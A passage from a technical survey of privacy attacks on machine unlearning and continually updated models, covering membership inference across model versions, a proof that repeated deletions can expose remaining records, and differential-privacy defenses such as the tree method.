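The attack relies on a difference between memorized and unfamiliar examples. A model that has memorized a photograph will usually classify it with near certainty both before and after other records are deleted. For a photograph it wasn't trained on, the model relies on general patterns, some of which may have come from the deleted records, so its confidence is more likely to change. Xue and colleagues first checked this by removing 5 percent of the training data from a small image network and estimating the effect on 100 retained and 100 unseen photographs. The effect was generally larger for the unseen ones.

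Let $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ be the probabilities that the two models give to a record's correct class. The attacker calculates

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}, \qquad \phi(\Delta) = \log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

The change $\Delta$ always lies between −1 and 1. The second formula stretches that range so the attacker can describe the values with bell curves, which have no upper or lower limit.

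To find the curves, the attacker trains four shadow models and makes 16 unlearned versions of each. The attacker collects the changes for records that stayed in the shadow data and for records that were never there, and fits one curve to each group. A target record is labelled "retained" if its change is more likely under the curve for records that stayed. Because this method uses the same two curves for every record, it needs far fewer shadow models than the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which needs separate curves for each one.

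Suppose both curves are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for retained records and 0.5 for unseen ones. A photograph whose probability moves from 0.99 to 0.98 has a $\phi$ of about −0.02, which is roughly nine times as likely for a retained record as for an unseen one. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.55, $\phi$ is about −0.51, which would be almost impossible for a retained record. The attacker here would label any record "retained" if its probability moved by less than about five percentage points, and would therefore mislabel an unseen photograph that both models classify easily.

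The researchers trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. They removed 5 percent of the training data (at least 1,250 images for CIFAR-10) and retrained from scratch. They tested the attack on 500 retained and 500 unseen images, so random guessing would score 0.50.

| Network and data | Accuracy from original model only | Accuracy from retrained model only | Accuracy from the change |
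|---|---|---|---|
| ALLCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ALLCNN, SVHN | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The second model clearly helps, but testing on equal numbers of members and outsiders makes the attack's flags look more reliable than they would be if most candidates were outsiders. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which only 100 are in the training data, and the attack is right 94 percent of the time for both groups. It would correctly flag 94 members and wrongly flag 594 outsiders, so about six out of seven flags would be wrong.

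Xue and colleagues also give a theoretical account. Let $M$ be the target's membership status, $s_o$ and $s_u$ the answers from the original and unlearned models, and $s$ the answers from either one alone. The extra information from seeing both is

$$\text{Gain} = I(M; s_o, s_u) - I(M; s),$$

where $I$ measures how much the answers reduce uncertainty about membership. Their theorem states that the gain is positive exactly when the change in the answers follows different distributions for members and outsiders. But the proof assumes that a single model's answers don't already contain the same information. If the original model alone identified every member, the second could add nothing, however differently the two groups changed.

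### Whether the deletion caused the signal

These models were unusually easy to attack. After 200 passes through the data, they classified every training image correctly, but only 81 to 93 percent of new ones. On SVHN, stopping after 10 passes lowered the attack's accuracy from 0.82 to between 0.63 and 0.68, and lowered the models' accuracy by only about 5 points. The paper concludes that early stopping balances privacy and accuracy poorly. That conclusion fits CIFAR-10, where the attack still reached about 0.81 and the models became much less accurate, but it seems too harsh for SVHN.

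The retrained ResNet18 also raises doubts, because its accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell from 81 to 67 percent after the deletion. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the network's complexity, but removing a random 5 percent of the data shouldn't normally lower accuracy by 14 points. When Carlini and colleagues removed 10 percent of the same dataset, accuracy fell by at most two points.

A perfectly retrained model has never seen the deleted images, so if the researchers had chosen them at random, it should classify them about as well as other new images. But it classified only 59 percent of them correctly, compared with 67 percent of the other new images. The other three models also did worse on the deleted images, by about 3 to 5 points. The deleted images may have been harder than average, or the researchers may have handled the two groups differently.

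The attack also works when retraining barely lowers the model's accuracy. On SVHN, the model lost only about half a point, and comparing the two models still raised the attack's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82. This makes the SVHN results better evidence for the attack than the higher figures on CIFAR-10.

A more basic problem is that Xue and colleagues report no control in which they retrained a model without deleting anything. Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Both models would fit the memorized images perfectly but would often disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the attack might work without any deletion. If so, people in the data would still be exposed, but an operator couldn't protect them by handling deletion requests differently. An attacker could also wait for a routine retraining instead of supplying 5 percent of the data.

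This matters for online learners, which usually continue from their existing parameters. Two successive versions share most of the randomness in their training, so they may differ less on unfamiliar images than two models trained from scratch. In the same paper, the attack was generally weaker against approximate unlearning, which also starts from existing parameters. The researchers' explanation is that approximate methods disturb the model's answers on retained records more than retraining does, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Either explanation would make the figures for full retraining a poor guide to how well the attack works on a model learning from a live stream.

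Differentially private training stopped the attack. The attack's accuracy against the retrained models fell to between 0.51 and 0.53, but the models' own accuracy on new images dropped by 33 to 43 points, leaving them right only about half the time. The researchers report only one noise level, so it is unclear whether less noise would have been enough.

### Retained records under five unlearning methods

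*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to sort records into retained, deleted and never used. For each record, the attacker notes the probability the model assigns to the correct class before and after unlearning, and gives both numbers to a small neural network trained on shadow models.

The attacker needs both the sum and the difference of the two probabilities because either one alone leaves two groups mixed together. Suppose a retained record scores 0.95 and then 0.94, a deleted one 0.95 and then 0.40, and an unseen one 0.42 and then 0.40. The difference separates the deleted record but is about the same for the other two, which the sum separates. This attacker needs to know less than the one in the dual-view attack, since it doesn't need to know the model's architecture or the unlearning method.

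The researchers first ran ML-Leaks, an older membership inference attack, separately on the models from before and after unlearning. The table shows the share of retained records that each attack labeled correctly, as a range across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 image classes.

| Unlearning method | ML-Leaks, before unlearning | ML-Leaks, after unlearning | New attack, both models |
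|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 72–82% | 86–93% | 95–96% |
| Sharded retraining | 63–73% | 74–80% | 80–89% |
| Sparsity (removes some weights) | 71–83% | 81–91% | 88–94% |
| SCRUB (trains a copy to diverge from the old model on deleted records) | 71–81% | 86–88% | 87–90% |
| Gradient ascent | 71–82% | 83–88% | 90–92% |

The share of retained records that the attacks labeled correctly rose after unlearning in all 15 combinations of method and dataset. Fu and colleagues conclude that the onion effect extends to retained records as a whole. But an attack that labeled every record "retained" would score 100 percent on this measure, so the rise could partly mean that the attacks became more likely to label any record "retained". The paper also gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same test of full retraining, and they differ by 2 or 3 points.

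A stricter test in the appendix limits false alarms to 5 percent, at which random guessing would identify 5 percent of retained records. After full retraining, the new attack identified 44 percent of retained records in CIFAR-100 and nearly all of those in TinyImageNet, but only 13 percent of those in CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs. The test is harder than ordinary membership inference because a deleted record labeled "retained" also counts as a false alarm, but the attack still often fails to identify retained records with confidence.

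The TinyImageNet figure comes from an extremely overfitted model. After retraining, it classified 99.98 percent of its retained images correctly but only 12.7 percent of new ones, and few operators would deploy a classifier with such low accuracy on new images. Another experiment varied the amount of overfitting and measured how accurately the attack sorted images into the three groups, where guessing would score about 33 percent. The attack scored 38 percent on CIFAR-10 and 41 percent on CINIC-10 when the models overfitted little both before and after unlearning, and 53 and 60 percent when they overfitted heavily both times.

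The conclusion about the onion effect also conflicts with the earlier experiment on random removal. Carlini and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 without making the remaining images easier to detect, whereas Fu and colleagues found that remaining images became easier to detect after they removed much less. The two groups used different attacks and measures, so both findings could be correct. The remaining images would also become easier to detect if the retrained model happened to overfit more. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the gap between accuracy on retained and unseen images grew from 24 to 26 points after unlearning.

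The new attack lost only a little accuracy when the operator deleted 0.1 or 0.5 percent of the data. This makes the attack more practical, because few attackers could control 5 percent of a dataset. But if the size of the deletion hardly matters, much of the signal may come from the retraining itself, as it may in the dual-view attack.

The kind of record deleted mattered more. On CIFAR-10, the attack's score for retained records was 80 percent when the deleted images were corrupted with heavy random noise, compared with 45 percent when they were the clean originals. An attacker who chooses what to submit could exploit this by planting strange images. However, the attack identified the corrupted images almost perfectly, so part of the improvement may come from no longer mistaking deleted images for retained ones.

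Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 5$ reduced the three-way attack to about the level of guessing, but it also lowered model accuracy by 9 to 18 points. This loss is large, though smaller than in the dual-view experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, gave a better compromise on CINIC-10, where it lowered the attack's score from 77 to 58 percent and model accuracy by less than one point.

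Fu and colleagues study an attacker who has no control over which records the operator deletes. They explicitly rule out planting records and then requesting their removal, so the study doesn't test an insert-and-delete attacker.

### Following a record through many versions

An online learner releases a long series of models, so an attacker can compare more than two. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran membership inference separately on the original and updated models and combined the results. On four public datasets, the combined attack worked better than both an attack on one model alone and an earlier attack designed for unlearning.

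One of their methods compares the loss on a candidate record across successive versions of the model. A large change suggests that the record was in the latest update. The risk was significantly higher when the incoming data changed abruptly than when it changed gradually. This may be because a model has more to learn from records unlike its earlier data, so each one has a more detectable effect. If so, a new user with unusual behavior would be an easier target.

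According to *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Michel and colleagues studied a more active attacker, an investigator who inserts a test record, or canary, into the data at a chosen time and then looks for its effect across the series of models. They worked out the best possible test, which compares how likely the observed series would be with and without the canary. They also designed two practical versions, one for someone who can see the parameters and one for someone who can see only the loss. Like Jagielski and colleagues, they covered insertions but not deletions.

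*Timing is Everything* considers an attacker who wants to know both when a record entered the training data and when it left. These times can be sensitive in themselves. For example, if a model learns from people's questions, knowing when it trained on someone's questions about a disease may reveal when that person was ill.

Comparing successive versions of the model doesn't work well here. In one example, the researchers removed a sentence at the 36th update and put it back at the 70th. In between, the model's confidence in the sentence kept fluctuating, sometimes by as much as at a real insertion or deletion. An attack that compared only successive versions wrongly placed the reinsertion at the 40th update. After a real insertion, the confidence quickly settled at a high level, but an attacker can see that only by looking at several later versions.

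The new attack therefore uses the model's confidence across the whole series of versions. The attacker builds a series of shadow models, adds and removes known records, and trains a neural network to recognize the patterns before and after each change. The network then labels each version of the target model as an insertion, a deletion or neither. A final step pairs insertions with deletions so that no record is deleted before it is inserted.

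In the main experiments, the researchers updated small language models 80 times and image models 60 times. Each update added and removed a small share of the data, usually 1 percent, and a record could enter and leave more than once. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of its "present" labels that were correct with the share of the record's actual periods in the data that it found.

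| Model and data | Present or absent in each version (F1) | Same, testing each version separately | Full periods of presence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, film reviews | 91% | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-2 Small, news posts | 84% | 65% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD questions | 90% | 66% | 91% |

The attack often found the exact update as well. For Pythia-70M on the film reviews, it matched 81 percent of entries to the correct update, compared with 64 percent for the method that tested each version separately. It also worked on Llama 3, a family of much larger language models, though those tests used only 40 updates and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters.

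High F1 scores are easy to reach when most records are present most of the time. The older method marked records as present in nearly every version and still scored 78 percent on the film reviews. The new attack scored 73 percent with access to a random half of the versions, which isn't clearly better than that crude strategy, and 48 percent with access to a quarter.

The choice of test records is a larger problem. About 99 percent of them entered or left the data during the experiment, the rest stayed throughout, and none were absent the whole time. The results therefore don't show how often the attack would assign a false history to someone whose data the model had never used, and a real attacker would usually have to consider that possibility.

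The method of deletion may also have helped the attack. To remove a record by fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on it with a deliberately wrong label. This lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer and probably leaves a clearer mark than retraining without the record. Other tests used gradient ascent and similar approximate methods. The study doesn't test perfect retraining, or an operator that only leaves deleted records out of future updates, in which case a deletion might cause no visible change in the model.

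Differential privacy reduced accuracy less here than in some of the two-model experiments. For Pythia-70M on the film reviews, a total $\varepsilon$ of 30 over all the updates cut the attack's F1 from 91 to 36 percent, while the model's accuracy on new reviews fell only from 43 to 40 percent. An $\varepsilon$ of 30 gives almost no formal guarantee, since one record can still make an outcome about ten trillion times more likely. It stopped this attack, but a stronger one might succeed. On CIFAR-10, the same setting lowered model accuracy from 72 to 52 percent.

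The attacker also needs access to old versions of the model. *Timing is Everything* argues that this is realistic because companies such as OpenAI let customers query dated versions of their models. But a service that released a new version every five hours would have to keep about 1,750 versions a year to offer the same access. Without an archive, the attacker would have to rely on answers saved from each version.

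### A live stream with an active attacker

None of these studies runs the full insert-and-delete loop on a live data stream. The dual-view attacker requests deletions, but only once and from a fixed dataset. *Timing is Everything* comes closer to a working online learner, because each model is trained from the previous one and records keep entering and leaving. But its attacker is passive, and the paper excludes attackers who insert records and then have them deleted.

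An active attacker could repeat its probes and adapt them to the model's answers, but it would have to distinguish the effects of its own requests from those of other users' requests. In the film-review experiment, each update added about 85 sentences and removed about 85 others. An attacker that changed one sentence per update would account for less than 1 percent of the changes, and its share would be far smaller on a large commercial service. These experiments did not test whether repeating the probes would average out the other users' effects.

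## The 2026 proof that a few deletions can expose almost a whole dataset

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* uses a proof to analyze an attacker who deletes its own records one after another and studies each result. None of those experiments tested such an attacker. Cohen and colleagues released the paper in February 2026 and presented it in June at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing at Harvard.

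In the June version, Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a task an operator can perform privately on fixed data, but that exposes the remaining records once people can delete theirs, whichever algorithm the operator uses. This result avoids an objection to the paper's median example, where a critic can blame the leak on the median itself. The proof covers every algorithm because a leak from a badly designed one, such as one that reuses its random noise, would show nothing about deletion in general.

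### The theorem

An operator can perform the task once with differential privacy and still give an accurate answer. But perfect retraining requires the operator to perform it again after every deletion. An attacker who owns a few of the records can then delete them one by one and reconstruct almost all of the others from the resulting answers.

The attacker's holding is "small" in the sense that it can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows, though it must grow without limit. For example, it could grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so squaring the size would only double the holding.

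The proof requires only that each answer be accurate for the records that remain, so it applies however the operator retrains. A faster unlearning method that gives equally accurate answers is just as vulnerable. To stop the attack, the operator has to give less accurate answers or stop updating them after deletions.

The basic version of the theorem gives the single answer weaker privacy than usual, because $\delta$ may shrink toward zero very slowly as the dataset grows. Researchers normally want $\delta$ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm could publish each record with probability $\delta$ and still satisfy the definition. With a million records and $\delta = 0.001$, such an algorithm would expose about 1,000 people. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is not standard, but note that it still prevents an attacker from reconstructing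 even 1 percent of the records. The theorem also holds for stricter settings if the attacker owns more records, with the number growing faster than $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

### Making a statistic answer one question at a time

The proof adapts a method from *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2021), which showed that some statistics are much harder to publish privately repeatedly than once.

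One example in the paper is a health agency that publishes the number of cases of the most common condition. Suppose that among 100 patients, 40 have flu, 25 have asthma and 10 have diabetes, so the agency publishes 40. An attacker adds 100 records of people who have only asthma. The agency now publishes the asthma total, 125, and the attacker subtracts 100 to get the real figure of 25. The attacker then adds 100 records of people who have flu and diabetes but not asthma, so every total is 100 too high. Adding another 100 records with only diabetes raises the diabetes total to 210, and the attacker subtracts 200 to learn that 10 real patients have diabetes.

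The agency can publish the largest total once with an error of about $1/\varepsilon$. But if it stays accurate while the attacker adds records, it ends up publishing every total, which requires much more noise. Jain and colleagues prove that over $T$ records, with enough conditions, the worst error must be larger by a factor of roughly $T^{1/3}$, or about 100 for a million records, ignoring logarithmic terms. For a simple running count, the factor is only logarithmic.

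The attacker in the earlier work inserts records but deletes none, and that work studied the size of the error. Cohen and colleagues use deletions and study whose privacy suffers. They describe this change of emphasis as essentially the only conceptual change they make to the earlier attack before refining it to use fewer records.

### Counting in threes

The first version of the proof uses the system described earlier, which publishes the number of items whose count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An item can be any possible record, such as "Alice has diabetes". Strangers hold at most one copy of each item, and the attacker wants to know which items they hold. The table follows one item that the attacker owns nine copies of.

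| | Attacker's copies | Total and remainder if no stranger holds the item | Total and remainder if a stranger holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 9, remainder 0 | 10, remainder 1 |
| After deleting two copies | 7 | 7, remainder 1 | 8, remainder 2 |
| After deleting a third | 6 | 6, remainder 0 | 7, remainder 1 |

The system counts the item only in the middle row, and only if a stranger holds it. The third deletion resets the probe.

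Adding or removing one record changes the published figure by at most 1, so random noise of about $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to protect a single answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noise is about 10, ten times larger than the change an attacker asking about one item would be looking for. The attacker therefore asks about a group of many items at once. It deletes two copies of every item in the group and reads the published figure, which is now a noisy count of the items in the group that strangers hold. It then deletes a third copy of each item and moves on to another group.

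### From noisy counts to individual records

Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct a dataset from enough noisy counts of this kind. Their attack used random groups. Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, found a simpler attack that fixes the groups in advance and needs only $n$ counts for $n$ possible items.

The method already works with four items, of which strangers hold items 1 and 4.

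| Group | True count | Noisy answer | Inside the group minus outside it, from the noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Items 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Items 1 and 4 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The attacker gets the last column by doubling each answer and subtracting the overall total of 2.3. To test item 4, it adds the figures for the groups that contain the item, subtracts the figures for those that don't, and divides by four:

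$$\frac{2.3 + 0.7 - 0.1 + 1.5}{4} = 1.1.$$

This is closer to 1 than to 0, so the attacker concludes that a stranger holds item 4. The same calculation gives 0.8 for item 1, 0.4 for item 2 and 0 for item 3, and rounding these values gives the correct answer for all four items. The calculation works because every other item is on the same side as item 4 in exactly half of the questions and on the opposite side in the other half, so its contribution cancels, and the errors partly cancel too.

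Dwork and Yekhanin's proof also limits the number of mistakes the attacker can make. If every answer is within $\alpha$ of the truth, the attacker gets at most $36\alpha^2$ items wrong. With about a million items and errors of up to 10, that is at most 3,600 mistakes, or about a third of one percent. The limit becomes useless when the errors reach about 170, because it then exceeds the number of items. In general, the attack works when the errors are well below the square root of the number of items, which here is about 1,000.

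*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) relates this threshold to sampling error. An operator could answer every question from a random half of the records and scale up the results, with errors of roughly the square root of $n$. Nobody could then reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, because half the records would have no effect on the answers. But the answers could still reveal everything about the other half, so preventing reconstruction doesn't necessarily protect privacy.

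The count-in-threes attack needs an unrealistic number of records. Each question can use up three copies of an item, so for $n$ questions the attacker starts with $3n$ copies of each of $n$ items. If there are 1,000 items and strangers hold half of them, the attacker needs three million records to expose the strangers' 500, which is 6,000 times as many records as everyone else has combined.

The attacker in the paper can only delete. If it could also insert, it could add one copy of each item in the group and delete those copies before the next question, so it would never need more than 1,000 records at a time.

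### Marker records that select the question

Cohen and colleagues reduce the number of records by changing the task. Dwork and Yekhanin's questions are fixed in advance, so the task can include all of them, and the attacker only has to control which one the system answers.

The data now contains ordinary items and identical marker records that carry no information. The system estimates the number of markers to within $k$, divides the estimate by $3k$, and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the result is 7, it answers question 7 about the ordinary items.

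Suppose $k$ is 30, so each question corresponds to 90 markers. With 630 markers, any estimate between 600 and 660 leads to question 7. If the attacker then deletes 90 markers, the system moves to question 6. When the number of markers falls halfway between two questions, the task accepts an answer to either.

The tolerance makes a single answer private. If the system had to count the markers exactly, one person's marker could change which question it answered. An estimate with an error of about $1/\varepsilon$ hides that person's contribution, and more noise of about the same size protects the answer.

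The attacker starts with enough markers to reach the last question, then deletes markers to move down the list. For 1,000 questions and $k = 30$, it needs 90,000 markers, compared with three million records before. It still owns most of the data, but the amount it owns now grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$.

### Batches of questions

In the final version, the system answers $t$ questions per round instead of one. The attacker needs only $n/t$ rounds, and therefore $3kn/t$ markers.

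To publish a batch of $t$ counts with differential privacy, the operator adds noise of roughly $\sqrt{t}/\varepsilon$ to each count, multiplied by a factor that depends on $\delta$. The attacker can tolerate errors up to about $\sqrt{n}$. If $t$ is a small fraction of $n$, a batch can be private and still accurate enough for the attack. The attacker needs more than one batch to reconstruct the data, and eventually collects all of them.

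Cohen and colleagues give no worked figures, so the table gives rough estimates based on their formulas. It assumes that each batch of answers is private with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-12}$, and that strangers hold half of the possible items. In every row, the attacker would classify more than 99.9 percent of the items correctly.

| Possible items | Strangers' records | Questions per batch | Attacker's markers | Attacker's share of the data |
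|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 10 | 9 million | 95% |
| 100 million | 50 million | 1,000 | 9 million | 15% |
| 10 billion | 5 billion | 100,000 | 9 million | 0.2% |

The number of markers stays the same as the dataset grows, so the attacker's share of the data can fall to almost nothing. But the attack needs nine million of these records, so the share is small only in an enormous dataset. The attacker also needs 100,000 separate answers. At one answer per five-hour Composer cycle, collecting them would take 57 years. Batches ten times larger would cut this to less than six years, but the attacker would then misclassify about 12 percent of the items. The proof isn't optimized to keep these numbers low, so a better attack might need far fewer records and answers.

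This construction doesn't require deletion. An attacker who added 90 markers at a time would step through the same questions in the opposite order. The attacker only needs to be able to change the data and see an accurate new answer. Deletion still matters in practice because an operator can more easily refuse new submissions than deletion requests from people with a legal right to withdraw their data.

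### Reading a stranger's value from cluster centers

The paper also describes an attack on k-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into $k$ groups of similar records. The attack uses two groups of numbers on a line. Lloyd's algorithm, the usual procedure for k-means, assigns each number to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until no number changes group. After every deletion, the operator reruns the algorithm on the remaining numbers and publishes the two centers.

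Suppose a shop divides seven customers into low and high spenders and publishes the average weekly spending of each group. The attacker is the customer who spends $20.

| | Low spenders | Published average | High spenders | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | $0, $2, $7 | $3 | $10, $10, $12, $20 | $13 |
| After the deletion | $0, $2 | $1 | $7, $10, $10, $12 | $9.75 |

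Before the deletion, the boundary between the groups is halfway between their averages, at $8. Deleting the $20 record lowers the upper average to about $10.67 and the boundary to about $6.83. The customer who spends $7 is now above the boundary and joins the high spenders, after which no one else changes groups.

If the attacker knew that the lower group had shrunk from three people to two, it could subtract one total from the other: $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 1 = 7$. It doesn't know the sizes of the groups, but it can work them out. Write $m$ for the original size of the lower group and $p$ for the number of people who moved. The attacker knows its own value and the number of customers, so it can express the upper group's new total in two ways and set them equal. With the shop's figures, the equation simplifies to

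$$p = \frac{10 - m}{7}.$$

Both $m$ and $p$ must be whole numbers, and with seven customers only $m = 3$ and $p = 1$ is possible. The attacker now knows exactly how much a stranger spent, but not who the stranger is.

If several people move together, the attacker learns only their combined total. The attacker can then delete a record from the other end of the line to try to make some of them move back. If three people move and two return, the difference between the two totals is the value of the person who didn't return.

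Cohen and colleagues simulated the attack on numbers spread evenly over an interval and on numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves. They gave the attacker a random share of the records and report that the attacker isolated someone else's value several times during a run. They don't report a success rate or say how success depends on the attacker's share.

The attack also depends on precise output. If the shop rounded its averages to whole dollars, the same calculation would give $m = 2$ and a customer who spends $5, and the attacker couldn't tell from the arithmetic that the result was wrong. The problem is worse in a larger dataset, because the formula multiplies any rounding error by the number of records.

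Clustering is a more realistic task than counting markers, but this attack isn't an example of the theorem. Exact averages aren't private even when an operator publishes them only once. Clusters can also be kept up to date privately as people join and leave, according to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Protecting the Undeleted*. The paper shows that some existing private algorithms for k-means also give answers that retain no trace of deleted records. The shop's problem is therefore that it publishes exact averages, which it could fix without refusing deletions.

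### How far the theorem reaches

Cohen and colleagues designed their task for the proof, and no business would choose its questions by counting blank records. Jain and colleagues' example of a health agency is more plausible, since an agency might well publish the number of cases of the most common condition. Their theorem shows that updates can't be both accurate and private there either, but it doesn't show that a handful of records would expose almost everyone.

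A neural network is further from the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes that the system must answer a known list of questions accurately, and that an attacker can choose among those questions by deleting records. Neither condition has to hold for a recommender or a language model. The theorem therefore can't predict how much a particular network would leak after retraining, and experiments on real models are better evidence of that. Of the practical attacks already described, Quan and Montana's attack on linear classifiers is the most similar to the one in the proof, because the classifier's weights depend exactly on totals that describe other people's data.

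An operator can't assure the people who remain in the dataset that they are safe just by proving that its unlearning method matches perfect retraining, because the theorem shows that perfect retraining exposes nearly all of them in at least one task. Meeting many definitions of approximate unlearning isn't enough either, since perfect retraining satisfies those too. To promise privacy, an operator has to prove something more about its own system.

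Kaplan and colleagues give private methods for computing sums and tables of counts. These methods handle deletions with roughly the error that privacy over a series of outputs already requires. It is still unknown whether large neural networks can be made to behave more like sums than like the marker task.

### Whether perfect retraining was ever meant to protect privacy

Defenders of perfect retraining can reply that its purpose is to give people control over their own data. When Alice deletes her record, she wants a model that no longer uses it, and retraining gives her exactly that.

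Cohen and colleagues accept that Alice should be free to delete her record even if the deletion exposes her. But they think her control over her own record can't justify exposing Bob, whose record stays in the data. In the June version, they credit Carlini and colleagues, who found the privacy onion effect, with first observing that one person's deletion can harm others.

Deletion-as-control, which Aloni Cohen helped write in 2023, is one of the definitions that fail to rule out this harm. It compares the real operator with one in an imagined world where Alice never contributed her data but everybody else acted as if she had. After the deletion, the operator's internal state should look much the same in both worlds. An operator who retrains perfectly passes this test because it keeps only the remaining records, which are identical in both worlds. The test doesn't cover what an observer learned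 about Bob during the process.

A defender of perfect retraining could also blame the task, since retraining only repeats a calculation that the operator has already chosen to publish. If repeating it is dangerous, the operator chose badly. This argument is convincing for the exact median but less so for the marker task, because an operator who checked that task before launch would have found a private way to perform it. The danger appears only when the operator adds support for deletions, so a standard for handling deletions might reasonably be expected to catch it.

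In 2020, Garg and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. It requires everything other people have seen to look, after Alice's deletion, as if she had never taken part. This would block the attacks, but it would also forbid a public bulletin board where people can post and later remove messages, since other users will have read them. It would forbid exact totals for the same reason.

Kaplan and colleagues argue against using perfect retraining as a privacy standard, because it determines what the outputs are without limiting what they reveal. They treat unlearning as keeping results consistent with the current data, and add a separate privacy requirement for the whole series of outputs. They also argue that matching a retrained model provides no meaningful privacy against someone who sees that series. That seems right, though perfect retraining still protects Alice from someone who sees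 only the final model.

Separating the two requirements clarifies the conflict between them but doesn't resolve it. In the marker task, an operator that gives an accurate new answer after every deletion will eventually expose Bob. The operator could protect him by answering once and ignoring all later requests, but then Alice would lose the control that perfect retraining was supposed to give her.

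## Guarantees against an adversary who chooses the deletions (2010 to 2026)

A deletion guarantee can protect people whose data is deleted, people whose data remains, or both. Its value also depends on whether the adversary sees one output or the whole series, and whether it can read each output before choosing its next request. An insert-and-delete attacker sees the whole series and chooses each request based on earlier outputs, but many published guarantees do not cover such an attacker.

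### Keeping a running count private

The broadest protection is privacy under continual observation, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2010. It protects everyone in the data against anyone who sees every output. The standard example is a running count. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing center that repeatedly publishes its total number of positive results so far. If the counts are exact, anyone can subtract each one from the next and work out every person's result.

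Adding fresh noise to each count isn't enough to protect the whole series. Suppose the center tests one person at each of eight steps. The first person's result affects all eight counts, so if each count is private with $\varepsilon = 1$, the whole series is guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 8$. To get $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole series, the center would need to add eight times as much noise to every count. It could instead add noise once to each person's result and sum the noisy results, but then the errors build up as more people are tested.

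The tree method is a compromise in which the center adds noise to the totals of blocks one, two, four or eight steps long, then builds each count from as few blocks as possible.

| Count after step | Blocks added together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

The first person belongs to four of these blocks, and nobody belongs to more, so each block needs four times the noise of a single private count. Each count adds at most three blocks. The center draws each block's noise once and reuses it. Reusing noise revealed a deleted value in the earlier example of two noisy totals, but here subtracting one count from another always leaves some noise. For example, subtracting the count after step 4 from the count after step 5 cancels the noise in block 1–4 and leaves block 5, with its own noise.

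The next table gives the standard deviation of the error at the worst step, for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ over the whole series.

| Method | 8 steps | About a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every count | 11 | 1.5 million |
| Noise on every person's result | 4 | 1,400 |
| Tree method | 10 | 130 |

With eight steps the tree isn't worth the trouble, but over a long stream it is far more accurate than the alternatives.

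An operator can handle a deletion by entering a −1 at the step when the person leaves. Someone who joins and later leaves then makes two entries, which doubles their $\varepsilon$. However many times an insert-and-delete attacker repeats its probe, the whole series reveals no more about another person than the guarantee allows. This protection reduces accuracy modestly for counts, but Jain and colleagues proved that the loss is much larger for some other statistics.

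### Training on private running totals

A model trained by online gradient descent is also a running total. With a constant step size $\eta$ and no projection, the parameters after $t$ records are

$$w_t = w_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_t),$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient on record $s$. The operator shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no record can contribute too much, and uses the tree method to add up the gradients. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, describe a system of this kind that publishes a new model after each batch.

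The guarantee holds even though the operator calculates later gradients from a model that has already learned from the first record. That model is the published one, which already contains the noise, so the first record affects later gradients only through outputs that are already private.

The original proofs for the tree method assumed a stream of records fixed in advance, but users react to the model, and an attacker chooses records after studying it. Chan and colleagues prove that such a proof still holds when records depend on the model's earlier outputs, provided that the method draws fresh noise in each round and other records can't change the protected record's privacy loss. The tree method meets both conditions.

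The protection covers a single event. A programmer who accepts or rejects 100 suggestions contributes 100 events, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each event weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$ for the programmer, which allows an outcome to become about 22,000 times more likely. Private training also makes models less accurate, by 3 to 43 percentage points in the experiments described earlier.

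### When requests depend on the published model

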